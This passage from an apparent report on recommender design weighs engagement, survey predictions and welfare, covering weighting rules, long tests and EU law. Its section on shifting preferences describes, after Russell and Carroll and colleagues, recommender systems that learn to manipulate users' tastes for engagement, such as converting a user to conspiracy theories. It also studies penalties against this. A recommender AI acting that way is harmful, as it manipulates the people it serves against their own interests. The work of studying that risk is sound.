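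A six-week test cannot show whether a feed gradually weakens friendships or helps someone learn a skill over several years. A null result can still rule out a large average effect on the outcome the researchers measured, among the participants and during the test. That is often enough to reject a dramatic claim about a particular ranking change.

### Narrower questions

User-level surveys work better when they ask about something the platform can directly affect. One company at the workshop said it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers but found it very hard to raise teenagers' general well-being.

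A survey about a specific experience can detect an effect with far fewer people than a survey about general well-being. Suppose 5% of a platform's users are bullied each month, and a new ranking reduces this to 4%. Asking users whether anyone had bullied them would detect the change with about 6,700 people per group. If bullying lowers a victim's general well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, the ranking raises average well-being by only 0.003 standard deviations, because it spares one user in a hundred. Detecting that change with a survey about well-being would take about 1.7 million people per group. The benefit is the same in both cases, but it is harder to detect in general well-being, which also varies with people's health, work and relationships.

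In one survey, Meta regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. In a 2020 test, recent changes to Instagram had not made bullying less common, but users who experienced it described it as less severe. Meta would have missed this if it had asked only about frequency. In another internal study, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

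Questions about satisfaction with the platform fall between narrow and broad questions. Facebook's 2018 change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, but other large surveys found little or no clear effect on satisfaction with the news feed. One internal document called such measures "often too noisy" for everyday decisions. A platform at the workshop suggested asking people about their most recent session instead, since they can remember it and fewer other things will have influenced their answers.

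The same approach can measure effects outside social media. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks felt less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. The evidence that loneliness fell is not very strong (p = 0.03), but the change in how participants spent their time makes it more plausible.

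Narrow questions about bullying or loneliness can rely on the kind of platitude that Hausman recommends. But a platform that asks only about bullying could reduce it by hiding all comments, including those from a user's friends. It would also have to ask about support from friends, and someone would have to decide how much support is worth losing to reduce bullying.

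## How can one ranking system use all three measures?

A ranking system has to score hundreds of posts as soon as someone opens an app. For each post, it can use predictions of what the user will choose and how they would answer a survey, but not a measure of welfare, because researchers can only estimate effects on welfare by comparing groups of people over weeks or months. So the system can score posts using predicted choices and survey answers, and its designers can use welfare outcomes to judge whether one version of the whole system is better for people than another.

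### A place for each measure

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, which offer a good way to organise the three measures. The typical metrics in the table are theirs, and the last column adds measures of preference and welfare at the levels where they could be useful.

| Level | Time span | Typical metrics | What could be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | Each visit | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Predicted survey answers |
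| Launch test | 1–2 weeks | Changes in clicks, posts seen and quality | Changes in actual survey answers |
| Holdout experiment | 6–12 months | Changes in posts seen, daily users and quality | Changes in welfare |
| Company goal | Ongoing | Daily users, revenue, quality | A stated aim for users' welfare |

None of the typical metrics directly measures preference or welfare, but most platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers in ranking.

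Engineers can use each level to test a guess made at the level below. If they put more weight on what users ask to see, they are guessing that users will be more satisfied with what they get. A launch test can check this within two weeks by surveying random viewers. A holdout experiment can check the further guess that getting what they ask for makes people better off.

A holdout experiment can only do this if the company has decided what "better off" means. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Instagram, wrote in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that Instagram ranks posts to create "user value", not to keep people on the platform for as long as possible. They said the company judges this value from research, surveys, outside experts and users' activity. YouTube tells video makers that its system aims to find videos people are likely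 to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. These goals don't specify what result would count as a failure. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube had this difficulty with an earlier goal. It had introduced two new internal metrics for judging videos while still deciding how to define quality.

### Scoring the three videos

The simplest way to combine a predicted choice with a predicted survey answer is a weighted average:

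$$\text{score} = (1-w) \times \text{chance of watching} + w \times \text{chance of "more like this"}$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the survey prediction. With the predictions from the three-video example, the scores are as follows.

| | $w=0$ | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 0.700 | 0.588 | 0.475 | 0.250 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.350 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.800 |
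| News explainer | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The fight leads by 0.35 when only watching counts. As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the fight's score falls by 0.45 and the lesson's rises by 0.45, so the lesson overtakes it at $w = 0.35/0.90$, or about 0.39.

The news explainer never ranks first, whatever the weight. It always scores 0.5, while the better of the other two videos scores at least 0.525, which is their score when they tie. If the explainer had a 55% chance on both measures, it would rank first for any $w$ between 0.33 and 0.44. A weighted average may therefore never rank first an item that is fairly good on both measures, even though such an item may be the best recommendation for someone who would ignore the lesson.

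The effect of a given $w$ also depends on how well the survey model distinguishes between videos. A weak model's predictions stay close to the average. If it predicted a 45% chance of "more like this" for the fight and 56% for the lesson, the lesson would rank above the fight only if $w$ were more than 0.76. A company that reports giving surveys "half the weight" may in practice have given them very little influence.

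Some platforms use survey predictions only when the model is fairly sure. Bakhshi and colleagues add a fixed bonus to a video's usual score if its predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76. They chose that threshold so that 80% of such predictions would be right. Below 0.38 they subtract a penalty that grows as the prediction falls, and in between they leave the score unchanged. This limits the damage from uncertain predictions, but somebody still has to choose the size of the bonus and the penalty.

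None of this helps the lesson if an earlier stage has already left it out of the pool, which may happen if that stage looks only for videos like those the user has watched. Meta uses its interest survey at both stages on Facebook Reels, first to help find candidates and then in the final formula.

Predictions can also be wrong because a user's history misrepresents her interests. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that shows people a written list of their inferred interests and lets them correct it. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being personally interested in it, and 29% were interests they no longer had. When a user deletes "street fights" from the list, she gives the system information that it could not get from any choice of $w$.

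Even with perfect predictions, the calculation would not show whether the user is better off with the lesson. To find out, a platform could randomly assign users to weights such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for several months and compare the groups' welfare.

### Who sets the weight?

According to *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), employees usually choose the weights based on experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. When these conflict, someone has to decide which counts most.

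Return visits counted most in at least one decision Facebook made in 2020. *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article from that November, describes how a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Because visits fell, the team then tried moving more posts down by a smaller amount. Facebook approved this version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent.

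Milli, Pierson and Garg propose a rule for choosing weights in users' interests. In their model, a system ranks two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. Each type of behaviour has two relevant properties:

- Its *value-faithfulness*, $F_j$, is how much likelier the user is to take action $j$ on the better item than on the worse one.
- Its *variance*, $\sigma_j^2$, measures how much the system's predictions of action $j$ would vary if engineers trained it on different samples of data.

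If the errors in the predictions are independent, the weights that give the better item the highest chance of ranking first are

$$w_j \propto \frac{F_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

A faithful signal should get less weight if it is hard to predict. Suppose a user is 10 percentage points more likely to like the better of two items, and 30 points more likely to give it a good survey answer. Suppose the prediction errors have a variance of 0.01 for likes and 0.06 for survey answers. Dividing each difference in probability by its error variance gives 10 for likes and 5 for survey answers, so likes should get twice the weight even though survey answers are three times as faithful.

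| Weights | Chance of ranking the better item first |
|---|---|
| Likes only | 76% |
| Survey answers only | 81% |
| In proportion to faithfulness (1:3) | 83% |
| Optimal (2:1) | 87% |

This gives platforms a good reason to keep some weight on engagement even if they care only about what users would value on reflection. It also means the best weight on surveys should rise as platforms collect more answers and predict them better.

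To use the rule, though, a designer must already know how faithful each behaviour is. Milli and colleagues tested it on 2017 data from a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction was worth one unit of value and that each other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". They calculated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. These rankings had more value by this definition than rankings that used Facebook's own weights, as expected, since Facebook's weights served a different purpose. More impressively, they also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites, though the definition included neither. However, the researchers did not ask users whether they valued the links they gave a "love" reaction.

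### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, offer a way to estimate how strongly each kind of engagement indicates value. They treat whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and calculate the probability that she values it given everything she did. This requires an *anchor*, a signal whose relationship to value they assume.

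They applied the method to notifications on Twitter, which told people about tweets they might like. The anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification she values. The method also needs three conditions to hold:

1. Whatever else a user did, her chance of pressing the button depends on whether she values the notification.
2. Pressing the button does not affect the other actions in the model.
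3. Once she has pressed it, the actions that led up to this, such as opening the notification, reveal nothing more about whether she values it.

The third condition follows automatically if everyone who presses the button dislikes the notification.

As an invented example, suppose an algorithm sends 10,000 notifications and users value half of them. Users click on 2,000, then like 500 of the tweets, and they press "See less often" 100 times. All 100 presses must come from the 5,000 notifications that users don't value, so each press represents 50 of those. If two of the presses were on notifications whose tweets users liked, then about 100 of the 500 likes went to notifications they didn't value, so a liked notification has an 80% chance of being one that users value.

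Now suppose that 60 of the 100 presses came after a click. By the same reasoning, users would have clicked on 3,000 notifications they didn't value, which is impossible because they clicked on only 2,000 in total. The calculation fails because people often click to find out what a notification is about before they reject it. Presses are therefore much more common after a click, so each press after a click represents fewer than 50 notifications.

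To correct for this, the researchers used a second set of notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of these. If users click on 14% of the random notifications, they should also click on 14% of the 5,000 they don't value, or 700. The 60 presses after a click then represent 700 notifications that users didn't value, or about 12 each. The two presses among the likes represent about 23, so the probability that a user values a notification they liked is now about 95%. For a click, the probability is 65%, because users valued 1,300 of the 2,000 notifications they clicked on.

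The real model covered more actions and used three days of data from millions of users. A diagram called a Bayesian network specified which actions could depend on which others. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a notification after each action, with and without a link in the network from opening a notification to pressing "See less often".

| Action | Without the link | Full model |
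|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Without the link, most actions appeared to be evidence against value, because they lowered its probability below the researchers' starting assumption of 0.5. An even simpler model, which treated all the actions as unrelated once value was known, gave mostly negative probabilities.

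The full model could also learn from combinations of actions. If someone opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, the probability of value was 0.91. If she clicked on the notification while already in the app and then spent just as long there, the probability was only 0.64, because she might have stayed anyway. A standard value model would give the long session the same weight in both cases.

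These results are plausible, but they are weak evidence that the method measures value. The researchers added the link after an earlier version gave implausible results, so the final results are plausible partly because of that change. They had an independent reason for the change, since the data showed that users were more likely to press the button after opening a notification. They did not compare the estimates with survey answers or test what would happen if Twitter ranked by them, though they recommend both checks.

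Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. At least a few random notifications must have been valuable to someone. The researchers warn that if Twitter's algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people might click its notifications more often for reasons other than value. In the worked example, the 65% figure for clicks depends entirely on the comparison with random notifications.

The choice of anchor determines what "value" means. Someone who replies to a tweet in anger may not press "See less often", because she wants to keep arguing, and the model will then count her reply as evidence that she valued the tweet. A user who watches fight clips against her better judgement may never press the button either. The method therefore estimates something close to a stated preference, based on one kind of objection, rather than welfare. A platform could instead use a survey answer as the anchor,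 if it was willing to assume how reliably the answer indicates value.

### Why the length of a test matters

Whatever formula a company uses, its launch tests can favour the wrong version if they end too soon. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos cut watch time at first but had raised it within three months, so YouTube would probably have rejected the change after a test of one or two weeks. Removing quality adjustments at Facebook made users more active at first but less active after two years, so a test that short would probably have favoured the removal.

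These reversals can happen when a change has an immediate effect and a slower one in the opposite direction. Suppose that demoting tabloid videos immediately reduces watch time by 1%, but people gradually learn to trust the recommendations more, which eventually adds 1.5%. If 12% of the remaining gain arrives each week, watch time will be down by about 0.7% after two weeks and 0.5% after three. It will break even in the ninth week and be up by 0.2% after three months.

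*Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a similar case in which Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. Analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. App use slowly recovered, and by the end these users were more satisfied and more active than they would have been with the usual notifications.

A holdout of six to twelve months would have detected the changes at YouTube and in the notification experiment. It might have missed the change in the Facebook quality experiment, where the published results don't show when activity began to fall behind.

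YouTube and Facebook's quality experiment both measured only behaviour, even in the long run. The later results are better evidence than the early ones about whether people came to see the feed as worth using, but they cannot show whether YouTube's viewers gained from the extra watch time or whether Facebook's users were worse off for being less active. To learn about welfare, a company has to ask users about it in the same long experiment.

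Waiting two years for every decision is impractical. A company can instead search its past long experiments for a measure available in the first two weeks that predicted the final result, then use that measure in launch tests. Survey answers are natural candidates, but a company that picks them because they predict the result can easily lose track of what the answers measure.

### Errors to look for

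A value model may count choices twice, rather than combine them with preferences, if both of its numbers come from the same behaviour. Suppose a survey model has learned little except that people give better answers about videos they are likely to watch, and it predicts a 62% chance of "more like this" for the fight, 50% for the explainer and 41% for the lesson. The fight will then rank first at every value of $w$. Meta's survey model runs this risk because it uses the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, although its improved accuracy shows that it has learned more than the old rules of thumb captured. A designer can check for the problem by taking videos with the same predicted chance of being watched and testing whether the survey model still predicts which ones viewers will rate highly.

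Calling a ranking rule a user preference can also hide a judgement of quality. According to Cunningham, engineers on Facebook's News Feed were told in 2020 to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality", and to speak only of what users prefer. If a company describes a penalty for untrustworthy sites as a user preference, nobody is likely to test whether users agree with it. Users may disagree, since platforms have often been disappointed to find that they rate sensitive content, such as partisan politics, fairly positively.

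Several platforms at the workshop had found at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys did not. If a company tries ten questions and keeps the three that predict return visits, those three will correlate with retention because of how they were chosen. As with Meta's question about returning, that correlation is no evidence that people return because they get what they prefer. The seven discarded questions may have revealed more about preferences, particularly if the answers showed that people keep returning to things they would rather see less of.

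A company can make the same mistake with a good question if it launches only those uses of the answers that raise retention. Meta describes ways it has used its interest survey and reports that all of them improved its main retention metrics. It would be more informative to know whether Meta would have launched a version that gave people videos closer to their interests but slightly reduced their visits.

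A measure can be a good guide to value among the posts people already see, but become a bad one when a system searches for the posts that score highest on it. For example, when Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry", it gave each five times the weight of a like. This may have seemed reasonable, because choosing a specific reaction takes more effort than pressing "like". But internal research found that the weight on "angry" led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

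One cause is prediction error. Suppose 1,000 posts each have a 50% chance of a good survey answer, and a model's predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points. The highest prediction will be about 82%, although that post is no better than the rest. The more posts a system chooses from, the more overrated its top choices will be.

Another cause is that content producers respond to the weights. Cunningham compares honest publishers, who choose the most clickable true headlines, with dishonest ones, who choose the most clickable headlines whether or not they are true. The most clickable headlines will then be false more often than average, and a system that rewards clicks will favour the dishonest publishers. Even honest producers may change what they make. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, European political parties told the company's researchers that they felt forced to make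 their posts more negative.

In the model by Milli, Pierson and Garg, this kind of gaming does not affect which weights are best for users, because both producers face the same costs and put in the same effort, so their efforts cancel out. They would no longer cancel out if one publisher could mass-produce outrage more cheaply than its rivals could produce anything else.

The meaning of an action can also change when the product does. Milli, Belli and Hardt give the example of Twitter's decision to play videos automatically, after which a video play presumably revealed less about whether the user wanted to see it. A platform can use their method to update its estimates regularly, but only if the anchor still means what it did before.

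Survey predictions can fail in the same ways as predicted reactions. A platform that adds them to its value model should therefore keep surveying random viewers and compare their answers with the predictions. If the average predicted answer rises by ten points and the average actual answer rises by only one, the system has mostly become better at finding videos that its survey model overrates.

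## What should designers do when preferences shift or conflict with welfare?

Even careful surveys and accurate predictions of viewers' answers can mislead a platform if its feed has changed what viewers want. A system that can shape tastes can get high satisfaction scores by making people want whatever it has most of. Suppose the user in the three-video example has no taste for videos of street fights in January. The system shows her a few every week, and by June she enjoys them and asks for more. Her survey answers are sincere, but they are weak evidence that the feed has done her any good, because she would give the same answers whether the change was good or bad for her.

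Creating a preference is not wrong in itself. A good music teacher creates the taste that her later lessons satisfy. But to show that her pupils benefited, she would need evidence other than their satisfaction, such as what they had hoped to learn or how their lives went afterwards.

### How changing tastes can pay

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that systems built to maximise clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable. Suppose a user is equally likely to want music or cookery on any evening. A system that has to predict which will be right half the time. If months of recommendations lead her to want music on nine evenings out of ten, the system can be right 90% of the time by always predicting music, without having become any better at prediction.

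This incentive is strongest when engineers train a system to maximise engagement over many future visits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one a system shows him scores −100 by his own standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. If showing him nothing scores zero, the total over $H$ visits is

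$$-100 + 100\,(H-1)$$

This is negative for one visit, zero for two and 800 for ten. A system that optimizes over one visit will therefore leave Bob alone, while one that optimizes over ten will convert him. The system only has to find that this sequence earns the most, so nobody has to program it to change Bob's mind.

Shortening the system's planning horizon does not solve the problem, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets the next click but makes users trust the feed less, and only a system with a longer horizon can take that loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

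There is much less evidence that real feeds do this. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes Russell's claim and asks for empirical support. Freitas-Groff also points out that showing someone a new YouTube channel can make her clicks more predictable without changing what she wants, because she has only learned that the channel exists.

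People also discover tastes they could not have reported beforehand. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this learning and finds that more experience does not always teach people more, because what they learn also depends on which things they experience together. If an app always sets its fight clips to the same loud music, for example, a viewer may never work out which of the two she enjoys.

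The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues offers some of the best evidence that a feed can change people's opinions. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of political opinions. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through it. The experiment did not show that users became more predictable or that X's system benefited from changing them. It also measured opinions, which can change because people learn new facts or come to believe false claims. Neither switch significantly affected well-being.

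### Estimating and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they launch it. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule for how people choose turns these into a prediction of her next choice.
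2. Use the model to simulate the new recommender. The recommender offers some items, the simulated user picks one, and the model updates its estimate of her preferences before the next round.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe" ones, meaning preferences that the designers have some reason to trust.

They use two safe comparisons. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences she would have developed with a feed of random items. They call the second kind of change "natural". Their training objective then values each chosen item three times:

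$$\text{score} = x \cdot u_{\text{current}} + x \cdot u_{\text{initial}} + x \cdot u_{\text{random}}$$

Here $x$ describes the item, each $u$ is a set of preferences, and each product measures how much a person with those preferences would value the item. A recommender that converts Bob does well on the first term and badly on the other two.

They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those parts. The table shows the average results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

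| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but users would have found its recommendations worthless by their initial standards. With the penalty, it lost about 30% of its engagement and did much better by both of the other standards. Some of that improvement was expected, because the engineers trained the system to maximise the sum.

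A real platform cannot observe preferences, so it would have to rely on the model. When the researchers trained the long-horizon systems on the model's simulated users, the penalised system still did better by the true preferences, with a sum of 15.5 against 3.4 for the unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.2. A designer could have used the model to choose the better system but would have underestimated how bad the other one was.

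Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation so that a long-horizon system would manipulate people. The method also requires designers to specify how preferences lead to choices, which is hard to do for real users.

### What would she have wanted otherwise?

The results depend on what counts as a safe change. A random feed is a poor substitute for having no recommender, since a person without one would search, ask friends or do something else. A random feed also reflects what is already on the platform. If creators have spent years making angry videos because the old algorithm rewarded them, a random feed will contain many of those videos.

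A system that rewards staying close to initial preferences will discourage people from outgrowing them. The earliest preferences on record may also have been partly shaped by a previous recommender, and the experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off will not restore people's earlier views.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. The table lists six of them.

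| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Rewards changing her tastes to ones that score well |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores any objections she had along the way |
| Those she had at the start | Can lock her into views she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
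| Every set she could come to have, all of which must favour acting | Often permits only doing nothing |

Of the other two rules, one forbids any influence on preferences, which can leave the system unable to do much, and the other makes it look only one step ahead, which still allows clickbait. Each of the eight rules either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

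### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that none of this accounts for whether the user welcomes the change. They define a meta-preference as a preference about one's own preferences and distinguish four combinations.

| | She likes it | She dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
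| She is glad to feel that way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She wishes she felt otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Street fights may be a guilty pleasure for the user in the three-video example. Guitar practice is a guilty hatred if it bores her and she wishes it didn't. She would then welcome a feed that gradually gave her a taste for practising, but not one that strengthened her taste for fights. The 2022 penalty could count equally against both changes in taste.

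People don't always want to lose their guilty pleasures, so designers also have to ask what people would like to enjoy in future. Someone might dislike mushrooms, for example, but wish they liked them. People also care about how their preferences change. Someone who wants to love the guitar may be happy for a teacher to inspire her, but object to an app that hides everything else until she gives in.

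Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. Asking about every video would exhaust users, and nobody can yet predict what one video will do to one person's tastes. A platform could more realistically describe a trend over several months and ask whether the user welcomes it. It should also ask before the change happens, because a user whose tastes have already changed may approve of the change for that reason. Ashton and Franklin admit that even then, a system might learn to change users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what their tastes should be.

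A change that someone wants can still make their life worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an assistant encourages him to become one, he will hate being a poet. The assistant would have satisfied his initial preferences but harmed him according to a hedonist theory of welfare.

### Respecting choices

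A designer who ranks the guitar lesson first because it is better for the user may be accused of paternalism, which means overriding someone's choices for her own good. One objection to doing this is that the user knows whether she has had an exhausting day and needs ten mindless minutes, while the engineer does not. Another is that adults are entitled to waste an evening and have not given the company the authority to improve them.

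The best objection to simply letting people choose is that a feed can't avoid influencing their choices. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Victoria Sgarro and Madhav Tipu Ramachandran argue that platforms form the preferences that their metrics then record. Platforms also decide which options appear and whether the next video starts automatically, so ranking by clicks is a decision about what to encourage.

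Anwar and colleagues, who model choice as a mixture of enrichment and temptation, defend their recommender against the charge of paternalism. They argue that if part of a user wants to watch fights and another part wants to stop, any ranking will favour one of them, so the designer is choosing which "self" to serve, not whether to be paternalistic. They also suggest letting users choose at the start between their recommender and an engagement-based one. They predict that users would always pick theirs, because the self making that choice is the one whose goals it serves.

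This is a good reply for users who really are divided in this way. It does not help with someone who enjoys fights wholeheartedly and has never wished otherwise, since moving them down her feed serves no part of her. The prediction is also a result of the model, and a real person might sensibly choose the engagement-based feed for a holiday. Offering the choice is still a good idea, particularly if users can change their minds later, because it lets them decide which of their motives the feed should follow.

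A feed that shows only what people have subscribed to would respect their deliberate choices more directly. But Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in a paper on improving the digital public sphere, point out that it leaves users to do all the finding and sorting themselves. The feed becomes unmanageable as a user follows more accounts.

### Serving considered preferences

Designers could also serve a user's considered preferences, which corrects her mistakes by her own standards rather than the designer's. Lazar and colleagues favour this approach, and propose recommenders that use language models to keep a description of each user's goals that she can read and correct.

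The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, recommends a similar aim for platforms. Its *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term user value by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats the settings people choose as the best evidence, where these exist. Otherwise, a platform can use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions based on what people have explicitly said. Small groups of users could also deliberate at length and advise on the design for everyone else. Engagement alone does not show that a recommendation has long-term value.

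Long-term user value is not a welfare standard, despite its name. If someone decides after careful thought to follow extreme dieting accounts, a feed that shows her those accounts provides long-term user value even if they make her ill. Some of the evidence of what users value is also less independent of the algorithm than it looks, since X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed.

The institute proposes surveying people outside the platform about whether they regret their time on it or feel they have lost control. Widespread regret would be good evidence that a feed was failing its users. Low regret would be weaker evidence of success, because people can get used to a bad feed or adopt the tastes it encourages.

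The main objection to serving considered preferences is that nobody can observe them. A designer has to infer what a user would want if she were calmer and better informed, and can easily substitute his own idea of what sensible people want. This risk is smaller when users have stated a goal themselves, and greatest when a company infers their goal from a few survey answers given by other people.

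### Protecting welfare directly

For the user with the dieting accounts, neither her choices nor her considered preferences will prompt the platform to act. A designer who aims at welfare directly can show her fewer dieting videos because they are dangerous to her, whatever she says. The case for doing so is most convincing when the harm is severe and nearly everyone agrees that it is a harm.

The best objection to putting welfare ahead of preferences is that designers replace the user's idea of a good life with their own. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) makes this criticism of recommenders built for social good, which tend to reflect their designers' goals and are evaluated by those same designers. It argues that users and creators should help design these systems, not just take part in studies of them. That would make the goals more legitimate, though a group can still choose something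 that is bad for one of its members.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a content moderation campaign meant to do social good unexpectedly made a platform more engaging. Users responded to the temporary campaign, the recommender learned from their responses, and the changes in engagement continued after the campaign ended. Higher engagement does not prove that anyone was worse off, but a company that judged the campaign only by its immediate results would have missed the lasting effect.

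### Judging the options people have

In *From Engagement to Empowerment*, Vineis and Tolomei (2026) propose judging recommenders by capabilities, Amartya Sen's term for what people are really able to do and be. They match the parts of a recommender system to concepts in Sen's theory to identify ways mainstream systems limit people's real opportunities. They also call for users to take part in redesigning these systems.

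The approach can reveal disadvantages that satisfaction surveys miss. Sgarro and Ramachandran note that a person who has adapted to poor internet access or low vision may report being as satisfied as anyone else. The approach also avoids some of the paternalism of aiming at welfare, because a platform can make something possible without making anyone do it.

Capabilities are harder to use for ranking individual items. In the three-video example, a designer would ask whether the user could find guitar lessons if she wanted them, turn off autoplay, and leave for another platform without losing her friends. The answers could justify large changes to the product, but they do not determine which video should fill tonight's free slot. Someone also has to decide which capabilities matter, and Sgarro and Ramachandran would leave this to public deliberation. Vineis and Tolomei present a position paper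 and a research agenda, so it is not yet known whether a feed built this way would be better for people.

### Users with different self-control

A single policy will not suit everyone, because people differ in how strongly temptation affects them. In the model by Anwar and colleagues, each user has her own weight on enrichment, $\lambda$. The table applies the invented scores from the earlier example to two users who would otherwise scroll through another app.

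| Option | Enrichment | Choice score, weak self-control ($\lambda = 0.25$) | Choice score, strong self-control ($\lambda = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 2 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| News explainer | 6 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| Guitar lesson | 9 | 4.50 | 7.50 |

If the system offers all three videos, the first user picks the fight and gets 2, while the second picks the lesson and gets 9. If it offers only the news explainer, both get 6. Restricting the menu therefore leaves the first user 4 better off and the second 3 worse off.

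A platform could try to estimate $\lambda$ for each person and adapt the feed, but a list of users with weak self-control would also be very useful to a company that wanted to exploit them. Letting people choose their own restrictions avoids creating such a list, though few may do so, as happened with Instagram's break reminders. A protective default that adults can easily switch off reaches more of those who need it and is only a minor inconvenience to the others.

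### Children

Each of the standards works less well for children. A ten-year-old's choices are poorer evidence of what is good for her, and her considered preferences are harder to infer because she is still forming them. She also has no settled earlier preferences against which to measure what a feed has changed. The case for protecting welfare directly is therefore stronger for children than for adults.

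Children's wishes should still count. A sixteen-year-old may have good reasons to look for information that her parents would rather she didn't see, and a feed that ignored her requests could harm her. A reasonable approach is to give a child's requests priority over her clicks, but to limit both where there is a serious risk.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act mostly gives adults information and choice. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Under Articles 34 and 35, these platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to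 people's physical and mental well-being.

None of these articles bans platforms from ranking adults' feeds by predicted engagement or requires them to rank by considered preferences. The option without profiling is not necessarily better for users, since some chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy posts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) notes that the Act leaves the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in place, so platforms must also follow the GDPR's rules on personal data.

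The law goes further for children. Under Article 28, platforms accessible to minors must take appropriate and proportionate measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets this duty. The duty is binding, but LexisNexis' *EU DSA Article 28 protection of minors* (2025) explains that the guidelines are a non-binding benchmark.

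According to the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), recommenders should prioritise what children explicitly say they want. They should use engagement signals only when this is in the child's best interests, and children should be able to reset their feeds. Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that platforms should, by default, switch off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" that reward daily messaging.

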